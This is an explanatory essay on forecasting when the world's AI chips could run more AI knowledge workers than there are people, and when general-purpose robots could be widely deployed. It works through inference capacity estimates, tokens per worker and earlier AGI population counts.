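# When AI knowledge workers could outnumber people, and when general-purpose robots could be widely deployed

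## The two milestones and how they are counted

Forecasters have tried to date two milestones in the automation of human work. The first is when the world will have enough computing power to run more AI workers than there are people. These workers are software that does knowledge work, such as programming, accounting, legal drafting and research, where the product is text, code, figures or decisions. The second is when general-purpose robots will do a large share of the world's physical tasks. A general-purpose robot can take on many different tasks in ordinary surroundings without anyone rebuilding or reprogramming it for each. Humanoid robots, which have a roughly human body shape, are one possible form.

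Published dates for both milestones range from the late 2020s to the 2040s and beyond. Some of that range reflects disagreement about technology, but a fair amount comes from people counting different things, so it is necessary to first define what is being counted.

### How one model runs in many copies

Most of the AI systems in question build on large language models, which are programs that contain billions of numbers called weights. In training, developers repeatedly adjust the weights to fit a huge body of text and other data. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. The model's input and output are divided into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and it produces output one token at a time.

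An AI model performs arithmetic to produce each token. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the basic rule that each weight in use contributes one multiplication and one addition per token. Kimi K2.6, an openly available model, has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, which makes about 64 billion FLOP per token. Processing the context, which is the set of tokens the model can use when it generates the next one, takes further operations. The number of tokens in the context, called the context length, strongly affects cost because the chips have to fetch stored results for the whole context from memory for each new token.

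Inference capacity is the number of output tokens per second that a stock of chips can produce from a given model at a given context length. The model and context length are easy to leave out but matter a lot. Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025 ranges from 500 million to 20 billion tokens per second, depending only on context length. Other writers count hardware instead, in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing performance. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total in January at 15 million. Converting such a count into tokens per second requires specifying the model and context length.

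Very large numbers of AI workers are conceivable because a developer can train a model once and then run as many instances of it as the available chips allow. Epoch AI calls this the "train-once-deploy-many" property. Developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of GPUs (the processors that do most AI arithmetic), while one running instance needs a few dozen, so the cluster that trained a model could later run roughly a thousand instances of it. People have to be trained individually, so adding a thousand tax lawyers requires a thousand people to go through law school.

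Epoch AI puts the property into a short piece of algebra. Let T be the computing spent on training a model, I the computing spent on running it, and f(T, I) the output. With the model held fixed, twice the running gives twice the output:

f(T, I) = g(T) · I

Developers can also trade one kind of computing for the other. They can cut training by a factor x and get the same output if they spend xᶜ times as much on running the model, for instance by letting it reason at greater length or try a problem several times:

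f(T, I) = f(T/x, I · xᶜ)

Setting x equal to T and applying the first equation leaves output proportional to I · Tᶜ. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At c = 1, doubling inference compute doubles output, and doubling both inference and training compute quadruples it, because more chips allow both more copies and better ones.

The trade usually holds over a few orders of magnitude at most, and the fourfold gain does not account for any fall in the price of what the copies produce. Epoch AI builds a simple growth model on this algebra, and lists strict proportionality between AI workers and output as one of the model's unrealistic assumptions. Ten thousand copies can answer ten thousand customer letters at once, but a project whose steps must be done in order gains little from even a second copy.

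### What counts as one AI worker

Counting AI workers by the number of running copies is ambiguous, because one loaded model can serve many users at once. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, a rack of 72 chips with Kimi K2.6 loaded serves about 870 users at once before extra users stop adding to total output, so the rack could be counted as one copy or as 870. With 25,000 tokens of input per request instead of 8,000, the number of users falls to 130.

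Operators can also choose between serving more users and serving each user faster. SemiAnalysis, a firm that benchmarks AI chips, reports that one type of Nvidia chip running models of the Kimi K2 family delivers 8,980 tokens per second in total when each user gets 64 per second, but only 733 when each user gets 141. The faster setting serves about one twenty-seventh as many users at once and produces about one twelfth as much output. Counting copies would therefore overstate the drop in output by more than a factor of two.

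The useful way to count AI workers is by the work they do. One AI worker is the amount of running AI whose output is as useful as that of one full-time human knowledge worker, regardless of how many words it produces.

Suppose an AI system needs 300,000 tokens, including those used for reasoning, to do an insurance clerk's daily work. (The number is invented for the example; real estimates differ widely.) Epoch AI takes 35 tokens per second as roughly the slowest speed that users find acceptable. At that speed, one stream of output running day and night produces about three million tokens in 24 hours. That is enough for ten days of the clerk's work, so the stream counts as ten AI workers. Part of the advantage comes from speed and part from running around the clock. Over an eight-hour day, the same stream would count as between three and four workers. If the clerk's daily work took 30 million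 tokens, ten such streams together would count as one AI worker.

The general rule is an identity:

**AI workers = inference capacity ÷ tokens per worker**

Token production and the tokens needed per worker must be measured over the same period. If each AI worker needs 300,000 tokens per day, that is about 3.5 tokens per second over 24 hours, so chips that produce a billion tokens per second amount to about 290 million AI workers. If each needs three million tokens per day, the same chips amount to 29 million. Because the count is inversely proportional to tokens per worker, a forecast based on a guess at that number is still mostly a guess, even if the chips are measured carefully. For a job that a model cannot do at all, the count is zero no matter how many tokens are available.

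### More than how many people?

"Outnumber" needs a comparison group, and forecasters slide between three of them.

Human knowledge workers are the smallest group, at about one billion. This number is uncertain because the term has no agreed definition. Futurum's *Frontline Workers*, a market study, estimates that there are about 715 million knowledge workers and 2.1 billion frontline workers. Forrester's *The Global Information Worker Population Swells To 1.25 Billion In 2018* gives a much higher figure because it includes anyone who uses a phone, computer or tablet for work for about an hour a day, which could include a courier with a routing app. Forrester counted 478 million in 2012, and the increase since then is surely due more to the spread of devices than to people moving into desk jobs. One billion is a reasonable round figure between the two studies, but it could easily be off by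 a quarter.

The world's labour force is nearly four times as large. Our World in Data's *Work and Employment* defines it as everyone who has a job for pay or profit, plus everyone without one who is looking and available to start. This leaves out students, retired people and unpaid carers. The International Labour Organization's *Global job quality stagnates despite resilient growth* projects unemployment of 4.9% for 2026, or 186 million people, which implies a labour force of about 3.8 billion. An independent calculation gives a similar figure. *ILO global estimates on international migrant workers* (Popova and Rakotonarivo, 2024) found that 167.7 million migrants made up 4.7% of the labour force in 2022, which implies a total of about 3.6 billion that year.

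The world's population is 8.3 billion. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which draws on the United Nations projections, gives 8.30 billion for 1 July 2026, and the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for the same month. This target is growing slowly, by 0.83% this year, and the UN projections in IPS's *Planet Earth’s Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026) peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

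AI knowledge workers are directly comparable only with human knowledge workers. The labour force also includes farmers, nurses and bricklayers, most of whose work cannot be done by generating tokens, and the world's population includes people who do not work, such as babies. The world's population of 8.3 billion is a useful marker of scale, but passing it would have no particular economic effect that passing seven billion did not.

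The choice of threshold has a fairly small effect on the date, though. Epoch AI estimates that inference capacity grows 3.4-fold per year. If that rate holds and tokens per worker stay constant, the number of AI workers would grow from one billion to 8.3 billion in about 21 months. If the number doubles each year instead, that would take three years. A tenfold error in tokens per worker would shift the date slightly more than switching from the lowest threshold to the highest.

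### Competent, numerous, in use

A forecast may also predict that machines will be able to do the work to an acceptable standard without hidden human help, that there will be enough of them, or that people will have actually given them the work. People announce each of these as the arrival of AI workers or robots, but they can happen years apart.

The identity for AI workers gives only the number that could run. It assumes they are competent and does not account for whether they are used. A claim that the world could run ten billion AI workers in some year could therefore be arithmetically correct even if no model can yet do a complete job, or if models can but most employers have changed nothing. Even current token use is a poor measure of labour. Epoch AI converts Google's published traffic into about 130 million output tokens per second, but many of those are presumably summaries on search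 pages, which replace very little paid work.

Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, can make a robot seem more competent than it is. A teleoperated robot can fold laundry well on video and may be commercially useful, but it moves human labour to another place instead of replacing it. Robot counts can also be ambiguous, because they may refer to shipments or stock. Shipments are the robots that makers deliver in a period, and the stock is all robots in working order at one time.

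The conditions also tend to arrive in a different order for the two milestones. Because chips are general-purpose, operators can load a more capable model onto chips already in data centres, so the number of AI workers competent at some job could go from almost none to many millions in a short time. Robot control software is just as easy to copy, but manufacturers have to build each body. Unless they build bodies well before the software is ready, which would be expensive and risky, large numbers of robots will come years after competent software.

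### What "widely deployed" could mean

"Widely deployed" can mean at least three things for robots. The weakest meaning is that manufacturers ship millions of general-purpose robots per year. A stronger one is that between 100 million and one billion of them exist. The strongest is that robots do most of the physical tasks that people now do.

If makers ship one million robots in some year, shipments double every year after that, and no robot wears out, the stock passes 100 million in the seventh year and one billion in the tenth. With growth of 50% per year, which would still be very fast for a heavy manufactured product, it passes 100 million in the tenth year and one billion in the sixteenth. In that slower case, two people with identical expectations about factories could give dates fifteen years apart and both be right, if one means the year one million robots ship and the other means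 the year the stock passes one billion. A date for "widespread robots" is therefore almost uninformative without a definition of "widespread."

Getting from a stock of robots to the work they do takes another identity:

**Robot labour = robots in working order × hours worked × share of tasks they can do**

The three factors cover all the conditions, namely the number of robots, their use and their competence. Excluding the billion knowledge workers, the labour force has about 2.8 billion people, whose work is largely physical or face to face. At 40 hours per week, they supply about 112 billion hours. A hundred million robots that work 100 hours per week and can do a tenth of the tasks they meet supply one billion hours, less than 1% of that. A billion robots that work the same hours and can do half of the tasks supply 50 billion, or about 45%. Both estimates assume that the robots work at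 human speed, which is generous. Even the top of the middle reading, with fairly capable robots, therefore falls short of "most physical tasks".

The share of tasks robots can do also limits how much work they can take over. If they can do a tenth of physical work, they cannot take over more than that tenth, however many are built. Most of the rest is done outside factories. The ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025) puts agriculture at more than 26% of world employment, much of it subsistence farming, where there is little money for machines. Cooking, cleaning and care at home add many more hours, but the 112 billion excludes those done unpaid because the people who do them are outside the labour force.

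## How many tokens the world's AI chips can produce

Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could produce 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second if they ran only Kimi K2.6. These 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. When Epoch AI published the estimate in May 2026, Kimi K2.6 was the most capable open model on its index, about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. An open model suits this estimate because its design is public, whereas outsiders know little about how closed models are designed.

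The calculation takes the token output of one rack of 72 chips and multiplies it by 48,000, the number of racks Nvidia had sold. It covers requests with 8,000, 25,000 and 128,000 tokens of input, each producing 1,000 tokens of output. The 8,000-token request is slightly larger than the average on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Coding agents, which are programs that use a model to write and test software over many steps, average about 25,000. The 128,000-token request represents a long coding session.

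### How a rack produces tokens

The chips answer a request in two stages. In prefill, they process the whole input at once and store intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache. In decode, they produce the output, reading the cache for each new token instead of processing the input again.

Both stages involve arithmetic, and both involve moving data between the memory and the parts of the chip that do the arithmetic. Since a chip can do both at the same time, Epoch AI assumes that a stage takes as long as the slower of the two:

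**time = max(computing time, data-moving time)**

A rack of GB200s can perform 720 quadrillion operations per second at 4-bit precision and move 576 trillion bytes per second in and out of memory. At 4 bits, each of Kimi K2.6's trillion weights takes up half a byte, so the model is 500 gigabytes.

For a request with 8,000 tokens of input, the weights require about 512 trillion operations (64 billion per token), which take the rack 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the context, brings the total to about 1 millisecond. Reading the weights from memory takes 0.9 milliseconds, but the rack does this only once for all the requests it processes together. Writing one user's cache, about 280 megabytes, adds 0.0005 milliseconds. For 100 such requests, prefill therefore needs 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and about 1 millisecond of data movement.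 Arithmetic is the limit because the chips apply each weight they fetch to thousands of tokens from every user.

In decode, moving data takes longer than arithmetic. The model needs each output token before it can work out the next one, so the rack has to read all 500 gigabytes again for every token. Over 1,000 tokens, this takes 868 milliseconds however many users share the rack. Reading the caches adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user. The arithmetic also takes at most 0.5 milliseconds per user, since each user gets only one new token per step. With 100 users, decode needs about 50 milliseconds of arithmetic and 918 milliseconds of data movement, so memory bandwidth is the limit and most of the rack's arithmetic capacity is idle.

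Batching, which means serving many users at once, spreads the cost of reading the weights over all of them. Chunked prefill then puts the idle arithmetic capacity to use. While the rack decodes for one batch of users, it also processes the input of the next batch, piece by piece. The time for a full cycle becomes the larger of the total arithmetic and the total data movement:

**cycle time = max(1.5 ms × users, 869 ms + 0.5 ms × users)**

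Each user gets 1,000 tokens per cycle, which gives the following results for one rack under ideal conditions:

| Users at once | Arithmetic | Data movement | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 ms | 870 ms | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 1,305 ms | 1,304 ms | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 ms | 1,869 ms | 667,000 | 330 |

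Arithmetic catches up with data movement at about 870 users, which is why extra users beyond that number add nothing to the total and only slow everyone down. If the rack did prefill and decode one after the other with 870 users, the cycle would take about 2,170 milliseconds and output would be 400,000 tokens per second, so chunked prefill adds about two thirds. (Epoch AI gives the decode arithmetic as 0.3 milliseconds per user in one place and 0.5 in another. The formula uses 0.5; with 0.3, the maximum would be about 770,000 tokens per second.)

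Speculative decoding reduces the number of times the rack has to read the weights. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass and keeps those that match the tokens it would have produced. Each correct prediction saves a reading of the full 500 gigabytes. Epoch AI estimates that this makes decode three times faster with a fixed number of users, but the whole process only 1.6 to 2 times faster, because prefill does not speed up. It also stops helping once arithmetic is the limit, since checking several tokens at once takes more arithmetic per pass. The main effect on a busy rack is that it reaches maximum output with fewer users.

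The more detailed calculation allows for attention work that does not overlap neatly with the rest. It gives about 610,000 tokens per second per GB200 rack and 36 billion for all the racks together.

### Correcting the theory with real runs

Real chips do not reach their rated speeds, and the theory so far does not include the time they spend communicating with each other. Epoch AI therefore fitted its model to 111 runs from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's collection of inference benchmarks. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6, with various Nvidia chips and settings. For each run, Epoch AI compared predicted and measured values for the delay before the first token and the time per token after that.

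It then adjusted three numbers to make the predictions fit. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The bandwidth figure is lower than Epoch AI expected, but it also accounts for the time chips spend communicating with each other. These corrections reduce the estimated output of a GB200 rack to 400,000 tokens per second.

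The size of the corrections varies widely between runs. Before correction, the theory overestimated measured speeds fivefold on average, but by less at high output. Epoch AI relies on that smaller error for its headline figures, but even the highest-output Kimi runs in the collection used systems much smaller than a full 72-chip rack, so the figure for a rack is an extrapolation.

Published benchmarks provide only a loose check on Epoch AI's estimate. The corrected figure works out to about 5,600 output tokens per second for each GB200. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* lists 4,594 tokens per second for the same chip and request size, at 50 tokens per second for each user. The two figures are close if both count only output tokens, as Epoch AI's does. If the benchmark also counts input tokens, output would be only a ninth of its figure, and Epoch AI's estimate would look much too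 high.

### Why long inputs are so expensive

For all the GB200s and GB300s together, the corrected model gives these totals:

| Input per request | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Output falls fortyfold from the top row to the bottom, while the input grows only 16-fold. Output would fall about sixteenfold if computation grew in proportion to input length. The rest of the drop comes mainly from attention. Doubling the context quadruples the arithmetic for attention, because the model has to relate twice as many tokens to twice as many others. Attention is a minor part of the work in prefill at 8,000 tokens but most of it at 128,000.

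Agents that work for hours tend to need the most compute per token. A coding agent's context fills up with the files it opens, test results, error messages and its own earlier output. Epoch AI notes that coding sessions can easily reach several hundred thousand tokens. Since an AI worker would have to do long tasks like these, the 500 million figure is a better starting point for counting AI workers than the 20 billion.

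It may be too low for that purpose, though, because Epoch AI treats each request as a single exchange and assumes the whole input is processed from scratch. In a real session, the operator can keep the key-value cache between steps and process only the new input. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the input is cached this way when it estimates the cost of coding tokens. Applying the same share to the 128,000-token case would remove well over half of the prefill arithmetic and could more than double output, if memory did not become the new limit. Better measurements should be possible soon because SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* now includes a benchmark of long agent sessions with many exchanges.

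### The rest of the world's chips

The estimate leaves out about 60% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and converts them to H100-equivalents based on their rated speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total at around 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, replacing the January figure of 15 million. This total tripled during 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, it would have reached about 45 million by the end of September 2026.

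Not all of these chips were running, because data centres need time to install them. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The capacity estimate counts every GB200 and GB300 sold as already running, so it is somewhat too high for its date.

If the missing 60% produced tokens as efficiently as the GB200s and GB300s, including it would multiply the capacity estimate by 2.5. The increase would probably be smaller, because a chip's rated speed is an imperfect guide to how fast it produces tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Chip comparison* found that Nvidia's B200 produces 8.3 times as many tokens per second as AMD's older MI300X when each user gets 33 tokens per second. Older chips may add much less capacity than their share of H100-equivalents suggests.

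### Chips that do not serve customers

A more important omission is that many chips are used for something other than language models. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they use much of it for other purposes. Meta, for example, uses a large share of its computing power to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

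Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (September 2026) estimates how much computing power the leading AI developers had at the end of 2025. Its central estimates are 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic and 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab. The ranges are wide. DeepMind's, for example, is 1.0 to 2.6 million. xAI had another 600,000 to 700,000, which brings the total for the five labs to about six million, probably less than half of all the AI chips in operation.

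The labs also divide their chips between serving customers and developing new models. OpenAI spent half of its computing budget on research and development in 2025, equivalent to about 900,000 H100s. Anthropic spent more than half on research and training. SemiAnalysis estimates that roughly 40% of Google's AI computing went to training at DeepMind.

The training run that produces a released model uses only some of the chips assigned to research. Denain and Wu list the other uses as running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data, and training models that the company never releases. Generating synthetic data is itself inference, so some of these chips produce tokens that no customer sees.

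These chips should be subtracted when estimating how many AI workers customers could hire today, but not when estimating how many the world could run, since most of the chips could run models for customers if their owners chose to. A company that expects its next model to be worth much more than its present one has good reason to keep a large share of its chips for development.

### Larger and faster models

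Kimi K2.6 is also cheaper to run than the best closed models. In Epoch AI's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored eight points higher on Epoch's index and cost 7.5 times as much per output token. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is gross margin and that Kimi's developer, Moonshot, sells at close to cost. If so, a GPT-5.5 token costs nearly four times as much to produce as a Kimi token, and the same chips would produce about a quarter as many.

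Measurements on DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open model, suggest that the gap can be much wider. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* reports that each B200 running this model produces 255 output tokens per second, with 8,000 tokens of input and each user receiving 75 tokens per second. Epoch AI's figure of about 5,600 for a GB200 running Kimi is 22 times as high. The difference comes partly from the size of the model (1.6 trillion weights, compared with Kimi's one trillion), partly from the faster service (Epoch AI requires only 35 tokens per second for each user), and partly from the hardware, since these B200s are not in 72-chip racks. Epoch AI's figure may also be too optimistic.

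The figure of 20 billion tokens per second can be roughly adjusted for all of these omissions. Adding the other chips at full efficiency multiplies it by 2.5. Counting only the chips in operation then cuts it by about 30%, setting aside half for training and other uses halves it, and assuming a model as expensive as GPT-5.5 divides it by four. That leaves about 4 billion tokens per second for short requests at the end of 2025, or 110 million for the longest. Nine months of growth at Epoch AI's rate of 3.4-fold per year would raise these to about 11 billion and 270 million. Each step is a guess, but the corrections partly cancel out, and Epoch AI's original figures are still reasonable to within a factor of a few for late 2026. Context length affects the result more than all of the corrections combined.

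### Traffic and demand

Measured traffic is well below these capacities. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports over 3.2 quadrillion tokens per month across Google's products, or about 1.2 billion per second. Exponential View, a technology newsletter that Epoch AI cites, estimates 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter for all providers together, or about 5 billion per second.

Epoch AI concludes that the GB200s and GB300s could serve all of this traffic with a model like Kimi K2.6, at least with short and medium contexts. The comparison understates the spare capacity, because the traffic figures very likely include both input and output tokens, while the capacity figures count only output. At eight input tokens per output token, 5 billion tokens per second include about 560 million output tokens, less than 3% of the 20 billion that the chips could produce.

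This estimate is hard to reconcile with the clear shortage of capacity. Pichai (2026), Google's chief executive, said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the company was still "supply constrained" in July. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has cut users' quotas at peak hours and that the hourly price of renting an AI chip has risen by about 30% this year. Training and larger models explain part of the discrepancy. Operators also need spare chips for busy hours, and many customers pay for faster service, which reduces total output. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that real systems produce considerably fewer tokens than estimated.

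Demand seems to be growing faster than supply, though a slowdown at Google weakens the evidence. Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens processed is growing around tenfold per year, both at Google and across all providers. By Google's own figures, its monthly total grew about fiftyfold from May 2024 to May 2025, from 9.7 trillion to 480 trillion tokens, and then about sevenfold over the next year, to 3.2 quadrillion.

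The traffic that developers send directly to Google's models has grown more slowly still, from 7 billion tokens per minute in October 2025 (Google, 2025) to 16 billion in the spring of 2026 and 22 billion in July. The latest quarter's growth is equivalent to 3.6-fold per year, close to the growth rate of capacity. A chip shortage could explain this by limiting traffic, in which case the figures no longer measure demand. Token counts also combine small and large models, so a tenfold rise in tokens need not require ten times the computing power.

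Epoch AI's other approach starts from the heaviest users, software engineers. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 per day on tokens, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about one million output tokens per employee per day. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If all of those daily users used tokens at Meta's average rate, they would need about 200 million output tokens per second. At Apple's reported limit, they would need about 4 billion.

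The top of that range is unrealistic for now, because Apple's $300 is a limit rather than an average and is more than many of the world's programmers earn in a day. But the bottom of the range, which comes from about 14 million people in a single occupation, is already 40% of what the GB200s and GB300s could produce with 128,000 tokens of input.

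## How much computing one AI worker uses

To convert tokens per second into a number of AI workers, forecasters need to know how much computing it takes to do a day of human knowledge work. They have estimated this from how fast people read, write and think, from the computing power of the human brain, and from the number of tokens models use on tasks that people have also been timed doing.

The estimated number of AI workers that a given set of chips could run depends heavily on the method used. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, estimates this number for the chips that OpenAI used to serve customers in autumn 2025. The estimate based on thinking speed was 80 million workers, the one based on timed tasks was 2.4 to 24 million, and the one based on the brain was about 100,000.

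### Words per minute

The simplest method treats a worker as a stream of words:

**AI workers = tokens per second from the chips ÷ tokens per second from one person**

The difficulty is deciding which words to count. People type about 52 words per minute on average and read about 238. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, put a person's internal monologue at 100 tokens per minute in a 2024 forecast. Epoch AI uses 380 words per minute, an estimate of thinking speed, because people think much more than they speak or write. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, chose ten words per second as a deliberately high figure for everything a person writes, says and thinks. At three quarters of a word per token, the rates are:

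| Benchmark | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Tokens per 8-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 52 | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| Internal monologue (Aschenbrenner) | 75 | 1.7 | 48,000 |
| Reading | 238 | 5.3 | 150,000 |
| Thinking (Epoch AI) | 380 | 8.4 | 240,000 |
| Writing, speech and thought (Davidson) | 600 | 13.3 | 380,000 |

The highest rate is about twelve times the lowest, which is a modest spread for this subject. A more serious problem is that the method equates one token from a model with one token of human thought. Epoch AI doubts this and notes that the ratio varies by task. GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate text than the estimate based on a person's thinking time, but it seems to need 3 to 33 times that estimate for programming tasks.

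The method also ignores quality. A model that produced nonsense at 5.3 tokens per second would still count as one worker at reading speed.

### The brain as a yardstick

Another method compares the arithmetic that chips perform with the arithmetic that would match a brain's abilities:

**AI workers = FLOP/s from the chips ÷ FLOP/s to match one brain**

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), written for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts, is the source of the usual figure for the brain. It mainly estimated how many operations it would take to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what it can do. This suggested that somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be enough.

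Carlsmith compared this with estimates from other kinds of evidence. One approach takes a part of the brain whose function AI can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. He gave this approach less weight, partly because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain. Another uses the brain's energy supply and Landauer's principle to set an upper limit. The principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. He also discussed estimates based on how much information the brain moves around, but had not checked them.

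He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He stressed that he is not a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists have no consensus on this.

The range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ spans a factor of 10,000, so a count of workers based on 10¹⁵ alone looks much more precise than it is. Carlsmith's estimate is also of how much computing would be enough, and a particular job may need far less. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies large numbers with a tiny fraction of the operations a brain would use.

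Limits on memory and bandwidth, however, point towards fewer workers. Carlsmith assumes that the chips have as much of both as they need, but chips processing long contexts often spend much of their time waiting for data. FLOP/s can therefore be a poor guide to how many agents a stock of chips can serve. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

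The method's biggest gap is that it leaves out software. Dividing by 10¹⁵ gives the number of brains the hardware could match in arithmetic, but most of that arithmetic is useless until someone trains a model that can do the job.

### Tokens spent on timed tasks

The most direct method is to give a model tasks that people have already completed and count the tokens it uses:

**AI workers = tokens per day ÷ (tokens per hour of human work × 8)**

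METR, a research organisation, runs tests of this kind to measure how long a software task AI models can complete. One task might be to debug a program, which typically takes a programmer an hour. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task of that length, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. At $10 per million output tokens, an hour of work cost $1 to $10, while a software engineer might earn $50 to $100.

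This is the best available method because it starts from finished work. However, it applies only to tasks the model can do, and all the evidence comes from software.

Other office work may need more tokens. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, an essay from early 2026, cites research on agents that operate desktop programs by clicking and typing. The agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people for the same task, and later steps could take three times as long as earlier ones.

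Multiplying the figure for one hour by eight also underestimates the computing needed for a job that takes all day, because each token takes more computing as the context grows. Failed attempts add to the total. If a model succeeds half the time and someone can easily spot the failures, each finished task takes two attempts on average, which doubles the tokens per worker. If failures are hard to spot, people also have to spend time checking the work.

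### Early counts

The first published counts of AI workers came before anyone had good data on tokens per task. They started from the computing used to train a model, because a developer can run the finished model on the same chips.

Davidson estimated how many copies of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could run on the chips used to train it. He assumed training used about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, which requires chips that deliver 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At 10¹² FLOP per token, those chips could produce 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies at ten tokens per second each. In 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted perhaps 100 million human-equivalents for a future model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted millions of copies that would each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

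An essay from November 2024 extended this approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do virtually anything a human professional can do. It used Epoch AI's projections of future training runs and assumed that each run lasts 100 days. It then compared five ways of estimating how many AGIs the training chips could run:

| Method | Main assumption | Number of AGIs |
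|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Computing per token grows in proportion to training | 7,800 to 5.9 million |
| Flat cost | Computing per token stays at GPT-4's level | 7.8 million for a 2025 training run, 6.1 billion for 2030 |
| Brain | Each AGI needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 28,000 for 2025, 22 million for 2030 |
| Chip performance | A company has 102 million H100-equivalents in 2030 | 20 to 750 million |
| Capability per token | An AGI needs 10 to 100,000 times as many tokens as a person | The other estimates, divided by 10 to 100,000 |

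Oddly, a bigger training run does not increase the number of AGIs under the fixed-ratio method. A run ten times as large requires ten times as many chips, but each token from the resulting model also takes ten times as much computing, so the two changes cancel out. The range in the table comes from using the ratios for GPT-3 and GPT-4 with different word rates. According to the essay, this method is the least convincing.

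The chip method starts from an estimate that one H100 could produce 256 tokens per second running GPT-4. With a 2030 model 100 times as large, each H100 would produce 2.56 tokens per second, so 102 million of them would produce about 261 million. Dividing that total by human reading speed gives 50 million AGIs. Using typing speed instead, and assuming better use of memory bandwidth, raises the estimate to 750 million.

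Capability per token is a correction to the other methods. If a model needs 1,000 tokens for work that takes a person one token's worth of thought, its capability per token is 0.001. The correct formula is therefore:

**AGIs = AGIs at equal capability per token × capability per token**

At a capability of 0.001, the 50 million AGIs from the chip method become 50,000. The essay's printed formula divides by capability instead of multiplying by it, which would make less capable models more numerous, but its tables multiply correctly.

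The essay concludes that the first AGI population would probably be between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions, with most methods giving results towards the upper end. It also suggests multiplying its estimates by three because AGIs do not sleep, by four if several companies or governments build them, and by two if developers stop training and use all their chips to run models. Together, these factors raise its average estimate, which excludes the ten highest and ten lowest values, 24-fold, from 61 million to about 1.5 billion. However, this average means very little because it combines estimates for different years that rest on conflicting assumptions.

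A reader of the essay objected to its reliance on the chips from a single training run. The reader argued that a company with a working AGI could outbid almost anyone else for rented chips and use them to do remote jobs, so AGIs might soon be running on most of the world's computing power. This objection is good if chip owners can rent to the highest bidder, but weaker if a government restricts where the model can run.

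The essay's correction for capability per token has held up better than the rest of it. GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens per task-hour, which implies a capability per token of about 0.03 to 0.3 when measured against Epoch AI's figure for thinking speed. At that rate, a 40-hour week of work takes 4 to 40 million tokens, whereas Aschenbrenner had expected a week to take hundreds of thousands.

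### From OpenAI's chips to seven million workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI used reporting by The Information, a technology news site, to estimate that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or about 480,000, for inference. It assumed that these ran at 5% to 30% of their rated speed, which gives around 10²⁵ FLOP per day.

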